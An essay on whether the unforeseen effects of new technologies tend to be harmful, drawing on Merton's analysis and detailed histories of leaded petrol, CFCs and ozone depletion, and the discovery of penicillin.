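# The historical record of unanticipated harms and benefits from new technologies

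## What counts as an unanticipated consequence

New technologies have effects that the people who introduced them did not expect. Chlorofluorocarbons, which chemists developed as safe refrigerants, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and a stray mould on a culture plate led Alexander Fleming to penicillin. Sociologists, historians and regulators have collected such cases for most of a century. One question is whether these cases give any reason to expect a new technology's surprises to be bad rather than good.

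Artificial intelligence has made the question a current one. Optimists reply that technology has, on the whole, made lives better. In *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, David Manheim agrees that this is true in the long run, but not for the people who live through the change. Manheim argues that farming brought some ten thousand years of worse health, and industrialisation about a century of harm, before the benefits spread, though vaccines and sanitation did good from the start. These claims concern a technology's net effect, which is separate from whether its unanticipated consequences were good or bad. A drug can have ten unforeseen side effects, all unpleasant, and still be worth taking for its expected benefit.

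A contributor to IEP Bocconi's *Artificial Intelligence*, a series of commentaries from a policy institute in Milan, argues that the unexpected effects of innovation, or "bite-back", are probably negative in most cases, but not all. Anyone who assumes this about a particular technology before looking at the evidence has an *asymmetric prior*, a starting expectation that its surprises will be mostly harmful (or mostly beneficial).

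There is also an argument for the symmetric alternative, though it works only where there is no information. Someone who knows nothing about the unforeseen effects of adopting a technology also knows nothing about the unforeseen effects of rejecting it. For all this person knows, any good or bad result of one choice could also follow from the other, so the two unknowns cancel. Past cases do provide information, as long as somebody can say which of them are relevant and what to count in them.

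### Merton's analysis

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the subject in his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". By purposive action he meant action with a motive and a choice between alternatives. Merton thought formally organised action, such as a company launching a product or a ministry releasing an insect to control a weed, was better suited to study, because an organisation usually has to state its purpose and an observer can then compare the result with that purpose.

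Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. The first is ignorance, which diligence cannot always remove. Some outcomes depend on so many interacting circumstances that they are, for practical purposes, a matter of chance, and prediction takes effort away from other things, so people reasonably act on estimates. The second is error, such as misjudging the situation, picking the wrong means, or assuming that what worked before will work again. The third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so badly that they never consider the others. The fourth is basic values, since people who act because their principles require it do not stop to weigh results. Merton's example, which came from Max Weber, was Protestant asceticism, whose hard work and thrift produced the wealth that then eroded it. The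 fifth is that a public prediction can change the thing it predicts. Marx forecast the growing misery of the workers, which helped persuade them to organise, and their unions held the misery back.

The five causes differ in whether they make surprises more likely to be harmful or beneficial. Ignorance seems neutral. The preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies of hazards, describes it as a source of both scientific discoveries and unpleasant surprises. Interest tends to make the surprises harmful, because a firm eager to sell its product has much more reason to look for further uses than for damage, and so is more likely to foresee the benefits. Self-defeating prediction keeps harms out of the record. When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, there is nothing to record, and the warning may even be mistaken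 for a false alarm. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a trade-press report on the European study, mentions the Y2K computer bug as a candidate for a future chapter on unnecessary precautions. Whether it belongs there depends on what would have happened if nobody had repaired the computers.

Merton warned that "unforeseen consequences should not be identified with consequences which are necessarily undesirable". Almost all studies of "unintended consequences" nevertheless now deal with the unwelcome side effects of policy, and the economist Albert Hirschman remarked in 1991 how easily "unintended" slides into "undesired". Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, found that later sociologists had accepted Merton's list of causes, extended it, absorbed it, applied it to another subject or replaced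 it with someone else's, mostly without taking notice of one another.

Merton also named two pitfalls that anyone collecting unanticipated consequences of technology will meet. One is the difficulty of attributing a consequence to an action. Strictly speaking, an action's consequences are only those things that would not have happened without it, but actual results come from the action and the surrounding conditions together. After a people in Madagascar took up wet-rice farming, private land ownership appeared, differences of status emerged, the nuclear family replaced the clan, and tribal government changed. The new farming method very likely had a part in all of these changes, but each further step in the chain leaves more room for other causes.

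The second pitfall is establishing what anybody intended. People often say afterwards that they meant things to turn out as they did, like the rider in Merton's anecdote who was thrown from his horse and declared that he was simply dismounting. In *Unintended by Design*, an essay on how designers and technology companies talk, Parvin and Pollock (2020) notice a modern version, in which designers readily claim unplanned consequences that turn out well and call those that turn out badly unintended. Both habits make unanticipated consequences look more harmful than they were, because a count will leave out some good surprises and include some harms that were foreseen. The remedy is to look for evidence of purpose in patents, prospectuses, letters and minutes written before the outcome, and to give little weight to memoirs.

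### Unanticipated, unintended, unheeded

In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, one of the most cited books in sociology, Merton later used "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, and "unintended" became the more common term. By the mid-2010s a Google Scholar search returned about 110,000 results for "unintended consequences" and about 15,000 for "unanticipated consequences". But the words differ in meaning. Every unanticipated consequence is unintended, because nobody can intend what they do not foresee, but people foresee many consequences they do not intend. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug knows its side effects and does not want them, but judges them worth bearing.

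Some policy outcomes are harder to classify because they are called unintended even though officials foresaw them. Susan Greenhalgh reports in *Just One Child* (2008) that Chinese officials foresaw that the one-child policy would lead to a shortage of girls, went ahead with it, and barred scholars from studying the sex ratio at birth. In 2010, 118 boys were born for every 100 girls. Writers often describe this shortage as an unintended consequence, which readers take to mean that nobody foresaw it. An explanation of such a case should account for the officials' choice to proceed, which calling it a failure of foresight excuses.

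Parvin and Pollock describe the same shift in how people talk about technology. In their opening scene, a composite of conversations they have had, a colleague tells an enthusiast for "smart city" traffic control about its likely harms: mass surveillance, exposure to hacking, and the environmental impact of all the sensors. He replies, "There are always unintended consequences," and the discussion ends, although his colleague has just anticipated each of them. The scene is an illustration, not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why "unintended" is a poor guide to what people knew.

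An *unanticipated consequence* is a result of introducing a technology, good or bad, that the people who introduced it did not expect. An *unintended consequence* is a result that nobody aimed for, though they may have expected it. An *unheeded warning* is a harm that somebody publicly predicted and that the people who introduced the technology dismissed or ignored.

The last of these overlaps with the other two. A manufacturer that sincerely dismisses a warning is surprised when the harm arrives, but if it privately believes the warning, the harm is unintended without being a surprise. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart until they see the company's internal records. The European Environment Agency's preface runs into this difficulty over asbestos. It dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, yet it also says the cancers that asbestos caused took "us" by surprise. Both can be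 true if "us" means the public or the governments of the day, but not if it means the factory inspectors who gave the warnings.

A consequence is usually called unanticipated if the people who introduced the technology did not expect it, partly because they leave records and partly because they made the decision. They may be bad judges. Santa Clara University's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* draws on Plato's story about the invention of writing to make the point that the designer of a system is not usually the best judge of the good or harm it will do, though the designer is often the person everyone asks. An engineer can be surprised by a consequence that is common knowledge among the people who work with the product.

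Whether a harm was unanticipated also depends on when the warning came. Some warnings precede a technology's general use, as with leaded petrol, and others come when it is already widespread. The scientific warning about chlorofluorocarbons came in 1974, more than forty years after the industry began, so it counts against those who kept selling them but hardly against the inventors. Separating true surprises from ignored warnings matters for policy, because more research might reduce the former but does little about the latter. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a second volume of cases, classes most of the cases in both volumes as "false negatives", where early warnings existed and no preventive action followed. According to the preface to the first volume, a lack of political will seemed to matter more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

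### Three claims that sound alike

The most explicit statement in the academic literature that unanticipated consequences tend to be harmful comes from Everett Rogers, who wrote the standard textbook on how new ideas spread. In its chapter *Consequences of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) generalised that the undesirable, indirect and unanticipated consequences of an innovation usually go together, as do the desirable, direct and anticipated ones. The chapter supports this with a single case. Among the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people in Australia, only men owned stone axes, and women and children borrowed them under rules that expressed respect for elders. Missionaries then gave steel axes to men, women and children. Older men began borrowing axes from women and the young, and the yearly gatherings where men had bartered for axe heads lost their purpose. The missionaries had hoped to improve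 living conditions and did not foresee these effects.

The 2003 edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* was still using this story twenty years later, but one story cannot show that the pattern usually holds. Part of the pattern also comes from Rogers's definitions. He calls a consequence anticipated when people recognise *and intend* it, and unanticipated when they do neither. Harms that people foresee but don't intend fit neither category. Since hardly anyone intends harm, hardly any harm can count as anticipated, and the anticipated consequences are bound to look good.

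Even a sound version of the generalisation would concern only how often surprises are harmful. People who expect the worst of a new technology may mean any of these:

- harmful surprises are more numerous than beneficial ones;
- harmful surprises are larger on average;
- the very largest surprises are harmful.

The three can differ completely. Suppose someone could score every surprise on a single scale of good and harm, and had three lists of ten surprises each.

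| List | Harms | Benefits | Harms more numerous? | Harms larger on average? | Largest surprise a harm? | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | seven of size 1 | three of size 10 | yes | no (1 against 10) | no | +23 |
| B | three of size 9 | six of size 1, one of size 12 | no | yes (9 against 2.6) | no | −9 |
| C | three of size 1, one of size 20 | six of size 8 | no | no (5.75 against 8) | yes | +25 |

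Each list supports one claim and refutes the other two. In list A, seven in ten surprises are bad but the world still ends up well ahead, while in list B, seven in ten are good but it ends up behind. Showing that most surprises are unwelcome therefore does not show that surprises do harm on balance. Real cases are harder to assess because they have no common scale, and the comparison may be between lives and convenience.

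The claim about the very largest surprises is the hardest to test against any list, because the largest may not have happened yet. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, uses Nassim Taleb's term "the Lucretius problem" for the mistake of assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst possible.

### Base rates, and what to ask of each case

Using past cases to estimate what to expect from a new one requires a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable cases. The set chosen as comparable is the *reference class*, and most of the argument is usually about that choice. All fourteen case studies in the European Environment Agency's first volume are about hazards, so a base rate of harm taken from them would be 100 per cent and would reflect only how the editors picked their cases.

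Manheim's essay shows that the wording of a question can determine whether the answer includes harms. To get past the two obvious examples, farming and industry, Manheim asked a chatbot to name the five largest technological transformations and then describe their near-term impact. The answers left out the harms. Manheim then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been net negative for most people at first, and the answers included them. Manheim admits that this was a leading question. Manheim also concedes that it is unclear whether AI belongs in a class with past technological revolutions or with something like the arrival of a new and cleverer species. Either class has very few members, and the differences between them could easily outweigh any rate calculated from them.

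Some of these problems can't be solved, but asking the same questions about every case helps. The European Environment Agency asked contributors to its first volume to date the early warnings, analyse how people used or failed to use them, and describe the resulting costs and benefits. For the second volume, it gave contributors seven set questions. Those questions suit a study of hazards, but five others are better suited to surprises that may be harmful or beneficial.

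1. What did those who introduced the technology expect, according to documents from the time?
2. Who had warned of the result, or hoped for it, in public, and when?
3. What happened, and how much of it would not have happened otherwise?
4. How long did it take before people recognised the effect?
5. Could anyone undo it?

The first two questions separate unanticipated results from those that were expected and those that were foreseen but ignored. Answering them takes some discipline, because after a disaster every early doubt looks like an accurate prediction. edie notes that the European authors had to judge conduct by the "spirit of the times", not by hindsight. The third question comes from Merton's pitfall of causes, and an answer to it is much more useful if it includes a number.

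Delay and reversibility can determine how serious an unanticipated harm becomes. A harm that appears within weeks and stops when use stops is a nuisance, even if it is common. Mesothelioma, the cancer that asbestos dust causes, appears decades after exposure, so by the time the deaths began to mount, a ban could not help people who had already breathed in the dust.

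## Leaded petrol and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer at General Motors, led the work that produced both leaded petrol and the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerants. The two are often listed together as technologies that went wrong, because both solved a real problem, sold worldwide and did global damage. But they differ greatly in how unexpected the harm was. Scientists had doubts about leaded petrol before it went on sale, while the warning about CFCs came only in 1974.

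### Engine knock and the lead cure

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of air and fuel vapour, and a spark ignites it. The flame spreads from the spark plug, and the hot gas behind it expands, which compresses and heats the gas the flame has not yet reached. If that unburnt gas gets hot enough, it ignites by itself, nearly all at once, and the pressure waves rattle the cylinder. Engineers call this knock. It wastes power, can wreck the engine, and gets worse the more the piston compresses the mixture. Knock therefore limited engine efficiency, because higher compression is one of the main ways to get more work out of the same fuel.

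General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead could improve engine performance (Michigan Public, 2021). The compound dissolves in petrol and breaks down in the heat of the cylinder, leaving a fine mist of lead oxide. Fuel ignites by itself through a chain reaction, in which short-lived fragments of molecules react to produce more fragments. Lead oxide removes the fragments before they can multiply, so the unburnt gas doesn't ignite before the flame reaches it. About one part in a thousand of tetraethyl lead was enough to have this effect.

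Lead that stayed in the engine fouled the valves and spark plugs, so the makers added a bromine compound that turned it into a vapour and carried it out through the exhaust. The fuel was therefore designed to release lead into the air of the streets.

Midgley's group also knew that ordinary alcohol prevented knock. But alcohol had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel, and General Motors could not control its sale through patents as it could with the lead additive. The choice of lead fits Merton's "immediacy of interest" well.

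### The warnings of the 1920s

In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned a superior that the additive threatened public health, because lead dust would linger near the ground on busy roads. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the company about the danger. Midgley replied that General Motors had considered it seriously, though nobody had done any experiments, and predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Within weeks Midgley had to stop work to recover from lead poisoning. Sales began in Ohio in February 1923.

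News reports usually start the story a little later. AFP's *World eliminates leaded petrol in ‘huge milestone’ for health, environment* (2021) dates the first concerns to 1924, when dozens of workers making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey went to hospital and five died. Some hallucinated and had convulsions before they died. A few days later Midgley washed his hands in the liquid and breathed its vapour in front of reporters, to show that small amounts did no harm. New York and several other places banned leaded petrol.

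The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales, and Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. Charles Kettering, Midgley's superior, and Robert Kehoe, the company's medical adviser, spoke for the industry. They argued that the country needed better fuel, that careless handling in factories had caused the deaths, and that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, and Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, opposed them. Henderson had predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

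The industry and its critics agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about the burden of proof. The industry wanted evidence of harm before any ban, while the critics wanted evidence of safety before any sale. Neither kind of evidence existed, so the outcome depended on whether sale was allowed by default.

Cumming appointed seven academics to look for harm. In about seven months they examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, some of whom worked with leaded petrol and some not. They found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for prohibiting it. They also wrote that wider use might create conditions quite unlike those they had studied, and that slight exposure over many years might cause less obvious chronic disease. They asked the government to keep investigating, but it did not, and for about four decades most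 of the research came from Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, which the industry funded.

### What lead did to children

Kehoe maintained that lead occurs naturally in the human body and is harmless below a blood level of about 80 micrograms per decilitre. His comparison was weak because the people he treated as "normal" were already surrounded by a great deal of industrial lead. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had kept finding stray lead in samples while measuring the age of the Earth, argued in 1965 that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount.

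Herbert Needleman and colleagues then looked for damage in children who seemed healthy. In a study published in 1979, they collected milk teeth, which store a record of past exposure, and compared 58 children whose teeth held a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth held little. After they allowed for differences between the families, the high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test. Such studies cannot rule out every other explanation, because poorer children tend to have both more lead in their bodies and other disadvantages. Stronger evidence came in 2005, when Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a rise from 10 to 20 with a further loss of 1.9. The loss per microgram was greatest at the lowest levels,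 far below the level that Kehoe considered safe.

A national survey linked the lead in Americans' blood to petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely in step with the amount of lead that refiners were adding to petrol. Refiners were adding less partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars used to clean up other pollutants.

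Poorer countries took much longer to phase out leaded petrol. As late as 2002, almost all low- and middle-income countries still used it, according to Atieno. Algeria used up the last stocks for road vehicles in July 2021, and the UN declared the end of its use on roads that August (DW, *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*, 2021). Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

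The most widely quoted figures come from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which credits the phase-out with preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saving $2.44 trillion a year. The money figure comes from a 2010 study led from California State University, Northridge. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* lists its main components as the economic benefits of better health, lower medical costs and less crime. The figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude, because a worldwide total has to extend results from the few countries with good blood-lead data to the many without, and the crime component is contested. When Anthony Higney and colleagues combined the published studies in 2022 and corrected for journals' preference for striking results, they attributed between 7 and 28 per cent of the fall in American homicide to lead.

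In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben published a narrower estimate with a clearer method. They took blood-lead surveys going back to 1976, inferred earlier levels from petrol consumption, and applied the known relation between blood lead and IQ to everyone living in the United States in 2015. They estimated a loss of 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person and nearly 6 for people born in the late 1960s. Atieno's figure of 5 to 10 points therefore looks right for the worst-exposed children and too high for the average one. The main uncertainties are the inferred levels before 1976 and the share of lead that came from paint and water pipes.

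### A refrigerant chosen for its safety

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks could kill people in their homes. General Motors owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, and in 1928 Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne began looking for a safer refrigerant. According to a lecture in the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque, replacing all the hydrogen atoms in methane or ethane with halogens such as chlorine and fluorine produces a very stable, non-toxic compound, and the choice of halogens sets physical properties such as the boiling point. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some of the new refrigerant in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, showing that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

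This time the demonstration was sound, because CFCs are safe to breathe in small amounts. They also ended a real danger in people's kitchens, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and solvents.

James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an extremely sensitive detector, was the first person to measure CFCs in the open air. He took the detector on a voyage to the Antarctic in 1971 and found the CFC CCl₃F everywhere. Writing in *Nature* in 1973, Lovelock and colleagues judged that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". The concentrations were only a few dozen parts per trillion, so this was a reasonable judgement about toxicity.

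Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, saw a different problem in the same numbers. In his Nobel lecture, published in 1996 as *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons*, he explains that the air held roughly as much CCl₃F as had ever been manufactured. If nearly all of it was still there, nothing was removing it, so Rowland and a young colleague, Mario Molina, asked where it would end up.

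They went through the ways in which the lower atmosphere usually cleans itself. CFCs do not dissolve in rain, they do not react with the air's natural oxidants, and the sunlight that reaches the ground passes straight through them. They therefore drift upwards for years until they are high in the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them:

1. CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl
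2. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
3. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the second step, a free chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the third, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can then destroy more ozone. The net reaction of these two steps is O₃ + O → 2 O₂. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that carries it down to the lower atmosphere, where rain removes it. The long lifetimes of CFCs were a second worry, because ozone loss would continue for decades after production stopped.

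Rowland and Molina could see this quickly because others had recently studied a similar reaction. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* describes how Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, showed in 1970 that nitrogen oxides can affect ozone in the same way. That work became urgent because governments were planning large fleets of supersonic aircraft, whose engines would release nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere. ESA's *Paul J. Crutzen* notes that the fleets never appeared, and that when Crutzen received a draft of the CFC paper in 1974, a model of the likely ozone loss followed immediately. Concern about the aircraft had helped prepare scientists to study the damage that CFCs were already doing.

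### The hole that the models missed

Manufacturers disputed the theory, and DuPont, the largest, promised to stop production if reliable evidence showed a danger. The United States banned CFCs from 1978 in most spray cans, for which substitutes were available. Other uses grew, and world production stayed at about a million tonnes a year from 1974 to 1990. The forecasts became less alarming, and by 1984 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences expected steady emissions to eventually reduce total ozone by only 2 to 4 per cent.

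In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over Antarctica had dropped to nearly half its level of the early 1970s. The loss was far greater than earlier calculations had suggested, according to the Nobel Prize's *Press release*, and researchers argued over whether the cause was natural.

The models had failed because they included only reactions between gases. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which hardly react with each other as gases. In the Antarctic winter, however, a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent, and it becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form even in the very dry stratosphere. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud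 particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up through the dark winter, and the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, where it cannot help to lock the chlorine up again. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone and become ClO. The 1974 cycle would then stall, since loose oxygen atoms are scarce at that height in weak light. But with so much ClO about, the molecules can pair up instead:

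1. ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
2. Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂
3. 2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

This cycle needs no free oxygen atoms. Its first step requires two molecules of ClO, so doubling the ClO makes the cycle run about four times as fast, which partly explains why the ozone loss came on so suddenly. In 1987, James Anderson's instruments on a high-altitude research aircraft recorded ClO rising sharply just where ozone fell.

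In *Polar Ozone Depletion (Nobel Lecture)*, Molina stresses how far a cause can be from its effect. The CFCs that opened the ozone hole over Antarctica came mostly from the Northern Hemisphere.

### The Montreal Protocol and the recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while Anderson's aircraft was still flying and before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. At first it required countries only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The parties tightened it repeatedly as the evidence came in, and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

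The most recent full assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP, published in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed in place. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports these dates and adds that the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. The full text of the next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

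The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, with a peak shortfall of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex and estimates that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

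The main aim of the 1987 Montreal Protocol was to protect the ozone layer, but phasing out CFCs also slowed global warming, because they are strong greenhouse gases. However, the treaty exempts substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces that exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes these emissions as larger than expected, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that, together with space debris, they could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

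### Bromine instead of chlorine

Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) considered what would have happened if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Chlorine is mostly held in inactive compounds, and only the conditions of the polar winter release it in large amounts. Bromine's equivalent compounds break up easily in ordinary sunlight, so most bromine is active everywhere and at all times. Crutzen estimated that bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. Bromine compounds would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole over the whole planet, in every season, during the 1970s, probably before anyone had the knowledge or instruments to identify the cause. Crutzen concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

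How lucky this was depends on how likely industry was to use bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine is scarcer and more expensive, and its compounds tend to be heavier and less stable, so a refrigerator company had good reasons to prefer chlorine. Industry did make some very durable bromine compounds, the halons, but mainly for fighting fires. Midgley was therefore more likely to choose chlorine, but none of the reasons for doing so had anything to do with ozone. Crutzen's point still holds in that cost and convenience determined how bad the damage would be, and they could have led to a different outcome. This matters when judging the size of technological surprises from the worst ones so far, because the same ignorance could have led to a much worse ozone hole.

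The Montreal Protocol also came at a fortunate time. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without it, in which CFC production grew by 3 per cent a year, and found that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065.

### Which one was a surprise

Nobody anticipated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. When Midgley and Henne made their refrigerant, no instrument could detect it in outside air. Sydney Chapman did not publish the first chemical theory of the ozone layer until 1930, and that theory involved only oxygen. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also made them harmful to the ozone layer, so more thorough safety tests of the usual kind would only have made the inventors more confident.

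Gradual ozone loss from CFCs stopped being an unforeseen harm in 1974, when Molina and Rowland predicted it. Governments heeded their warning only in part, and manufacturers made more CFCs in the sixteen years after it, at about a million tonnes a year, than in all the years before. The Antarctic ozone hole, however, surprised even Molina and Rowland.

The harm from leaded petrol, by contrast, was largely foreseen, and the warnings went unheeded. Nobody in 1925 predicted a loss of IQ points in children who seemed well, so that part of the harm can fairly count as unforeseen. But Henderson and Hamilton publicly predicted slow, widespread poisoning while leaded petrol was still a regional product, and the government's own committee described the possibility that later proved real. General Motors could have started to test Clark's worry in 1922 by using existing chemical methods to measure the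 lead in street dust and in the people who breathed it.

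## Penicillin and the share of discoveries that were unplanned

Penicillin is the usual example of a surprise that turned out well, in contrast to leaded petrol and CFCs. A stray mould landed on a plate in Alexander Fleming's laboratory in 1928, but chemists and doctors needed more than a decade of deliberate work, which the popular version leaves out, to make a drug from it. Researchers count such cases differently, and their estimates of the share of advances that were unplanned range from almost none to well over half.

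### The contaminated plate

Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, was studying staphylococci, bacteria that cause boils and wound infections. In *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium* (1929), he wrote that he had set some culture plates aside on the bench and looked at them from time to time, which exposed them to whatever was in the air. A large colony of mould grew on one plate, and the staphylococci around it turned transparent because their cells were dissolving.

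The biographer Gwyn Macfarlane thought the events behind this plate almost unbelievably improbable, and *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?* (Sand, 2019) quotes his list of them. A rare mould that makes penicillin landed on the plate. Fleming happened not to incubate the plate and left it on the bench during his holiday, when the weather was cool and then warm. On his return he saw nothing interesting and threw the plate into a tray of disinfectant, but it stayed clear of the liquid. Then a former colleague visited, and Fleming picked the plate out to show him.

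The weather mattered because penicillin kills bacteria only while they are growing and dividing. The mould grows fastest at about 20 °C, whereas staphylococci grow best near body temperature. The cool days let the mould establish itself before bacteria covered the plate, and the warm days then caused the bacteria to grow within reach of the penicillin.

Some of these events were less accidental than the list suggests. According to the biographical article *Alexander Fleming*, he was preparing a textbook chapter on staphylococci and deliberately left the plates out for about a month to see how room temperature affected the colonies. The spore probably came from a mycology laboratory downstairs, and Fleming called the mould "not uncommon in the air of the laboratory". But the right strain was scarce. He tested several other kinds of mould and eight strains of *Penicillium*, and only one of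 them, which looked exactly like the original, stopped bacteria.

Fleming was also unusually well prepared to notice the effect. In 1921 he found that his own nasal mucus dissolved certain bacteria, and he spent years studying lysozyme, the substance responsible, in tears and other tissues.

Multiplying Macfarlane's chances together would give the odds of this one route to penicillin, but people had come close by others. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks, Chinese and Romans put mouldy bread on infected wounds, according to the review *The Cell Wall, Cell Membrane and Virulence Factors of Staphylococcus aureus*. In 1870 the physiologist John Burdon-Sanderson noticed that bacteria did not grow in culture fluid covered with mould. In 1897 Ernest Duchesne, a French army medical student, reported that a *Penicillium* mould protected guinea pigs from typhoid bacteria. His mould probably made some other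 substance, because Fleming's penicillin had no effect on typhoid bacteria. None of these observations led to a drug, so noticing that mould could stop bacteria was evidently not the hardest step.

### From mould to medicine

Fleming had modest expectations for penicillin in 1929. The use he described at greatest length was a laboratory one, isolating *B. influenzae*, a bacterium that other throat microbes tend to crowd out. Penicillin killed most of those microbes but not *B. influenzae*. He and a colleague tried this on swabs from 25 nurses with influenza, spreading a few drops of penicillin over half of each plate.

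The encyclopedia entry *Fleming, Alexander* quotes Fleming's suggestion that penicillin "may be an efficient antiseptic". It was no more toxic to a rabbit than plain broth, and patients whose infected wounds he washed with it showed no ill effects. But it worked slowly. Even at 30 or 40 times the strength that stopped staphylococci from growing, it took more than four and a half hours to kill them all. The broth could also lose almost all its power within a fortnight. Fleming could not purify the compound, and *The Discovery of Penicillin* describes how he sent the mould to anyone who asked, hoping that somebody else could.

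A few doctors tried the crude broth. Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, used it to cure eye infections in newborn babies in 1930 (Henry, 2019, *Etymologia*), but hardly anyone followed this up.

In 1938 Howard Florey, a pathologist at Oxford, and Ernst Chain, a biochemist in his department, took up the work on penicillin. Chain had been studying lysozyme and found Fleming's paper while reading about other substances that attack bacteria. In May 1940 the Oxford team gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the treated mice were alive. Chain and a colleague also reported that year that some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin. This was a first sign of resistance, which *The Silent Pandemic* dates to before the drug's medical use.

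Britain was at war, so Florey took the mould to the United States, where government laboratories and drug companies worked out how to grow it in bulk. One laboratory was looking for a better strain when an aide, Mary Hunt, noticed a mould on a rotten cantaloupe in a fruit market. It yielded far more penicillin than Fleming's. Hunt's find was lucky, but it was useful because the laboratory was already testing moulds.

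Other researchers were searching for antibacterial drugs on purpose, as *Why Do Antibiotics Exist?* describes. The German scientist Paul Ehrlich reasoned that a chemical might kill a microbe without harming the patient, and his team's 606th preparation became salvarsan, a treatment for syphilis. In 1935 Gerhard Domagk showed that a red dye, prontosil, worked against streptococci. Without Fleming's plate, doctors would still have had some antibacterial drugs, though with worse side effects. Nobody knows how much later they would have had penicillin. The accident supplied a clue and a strain of mould, but most of the work of turning them into a medicine was planned.

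### Four kinds of serendipity

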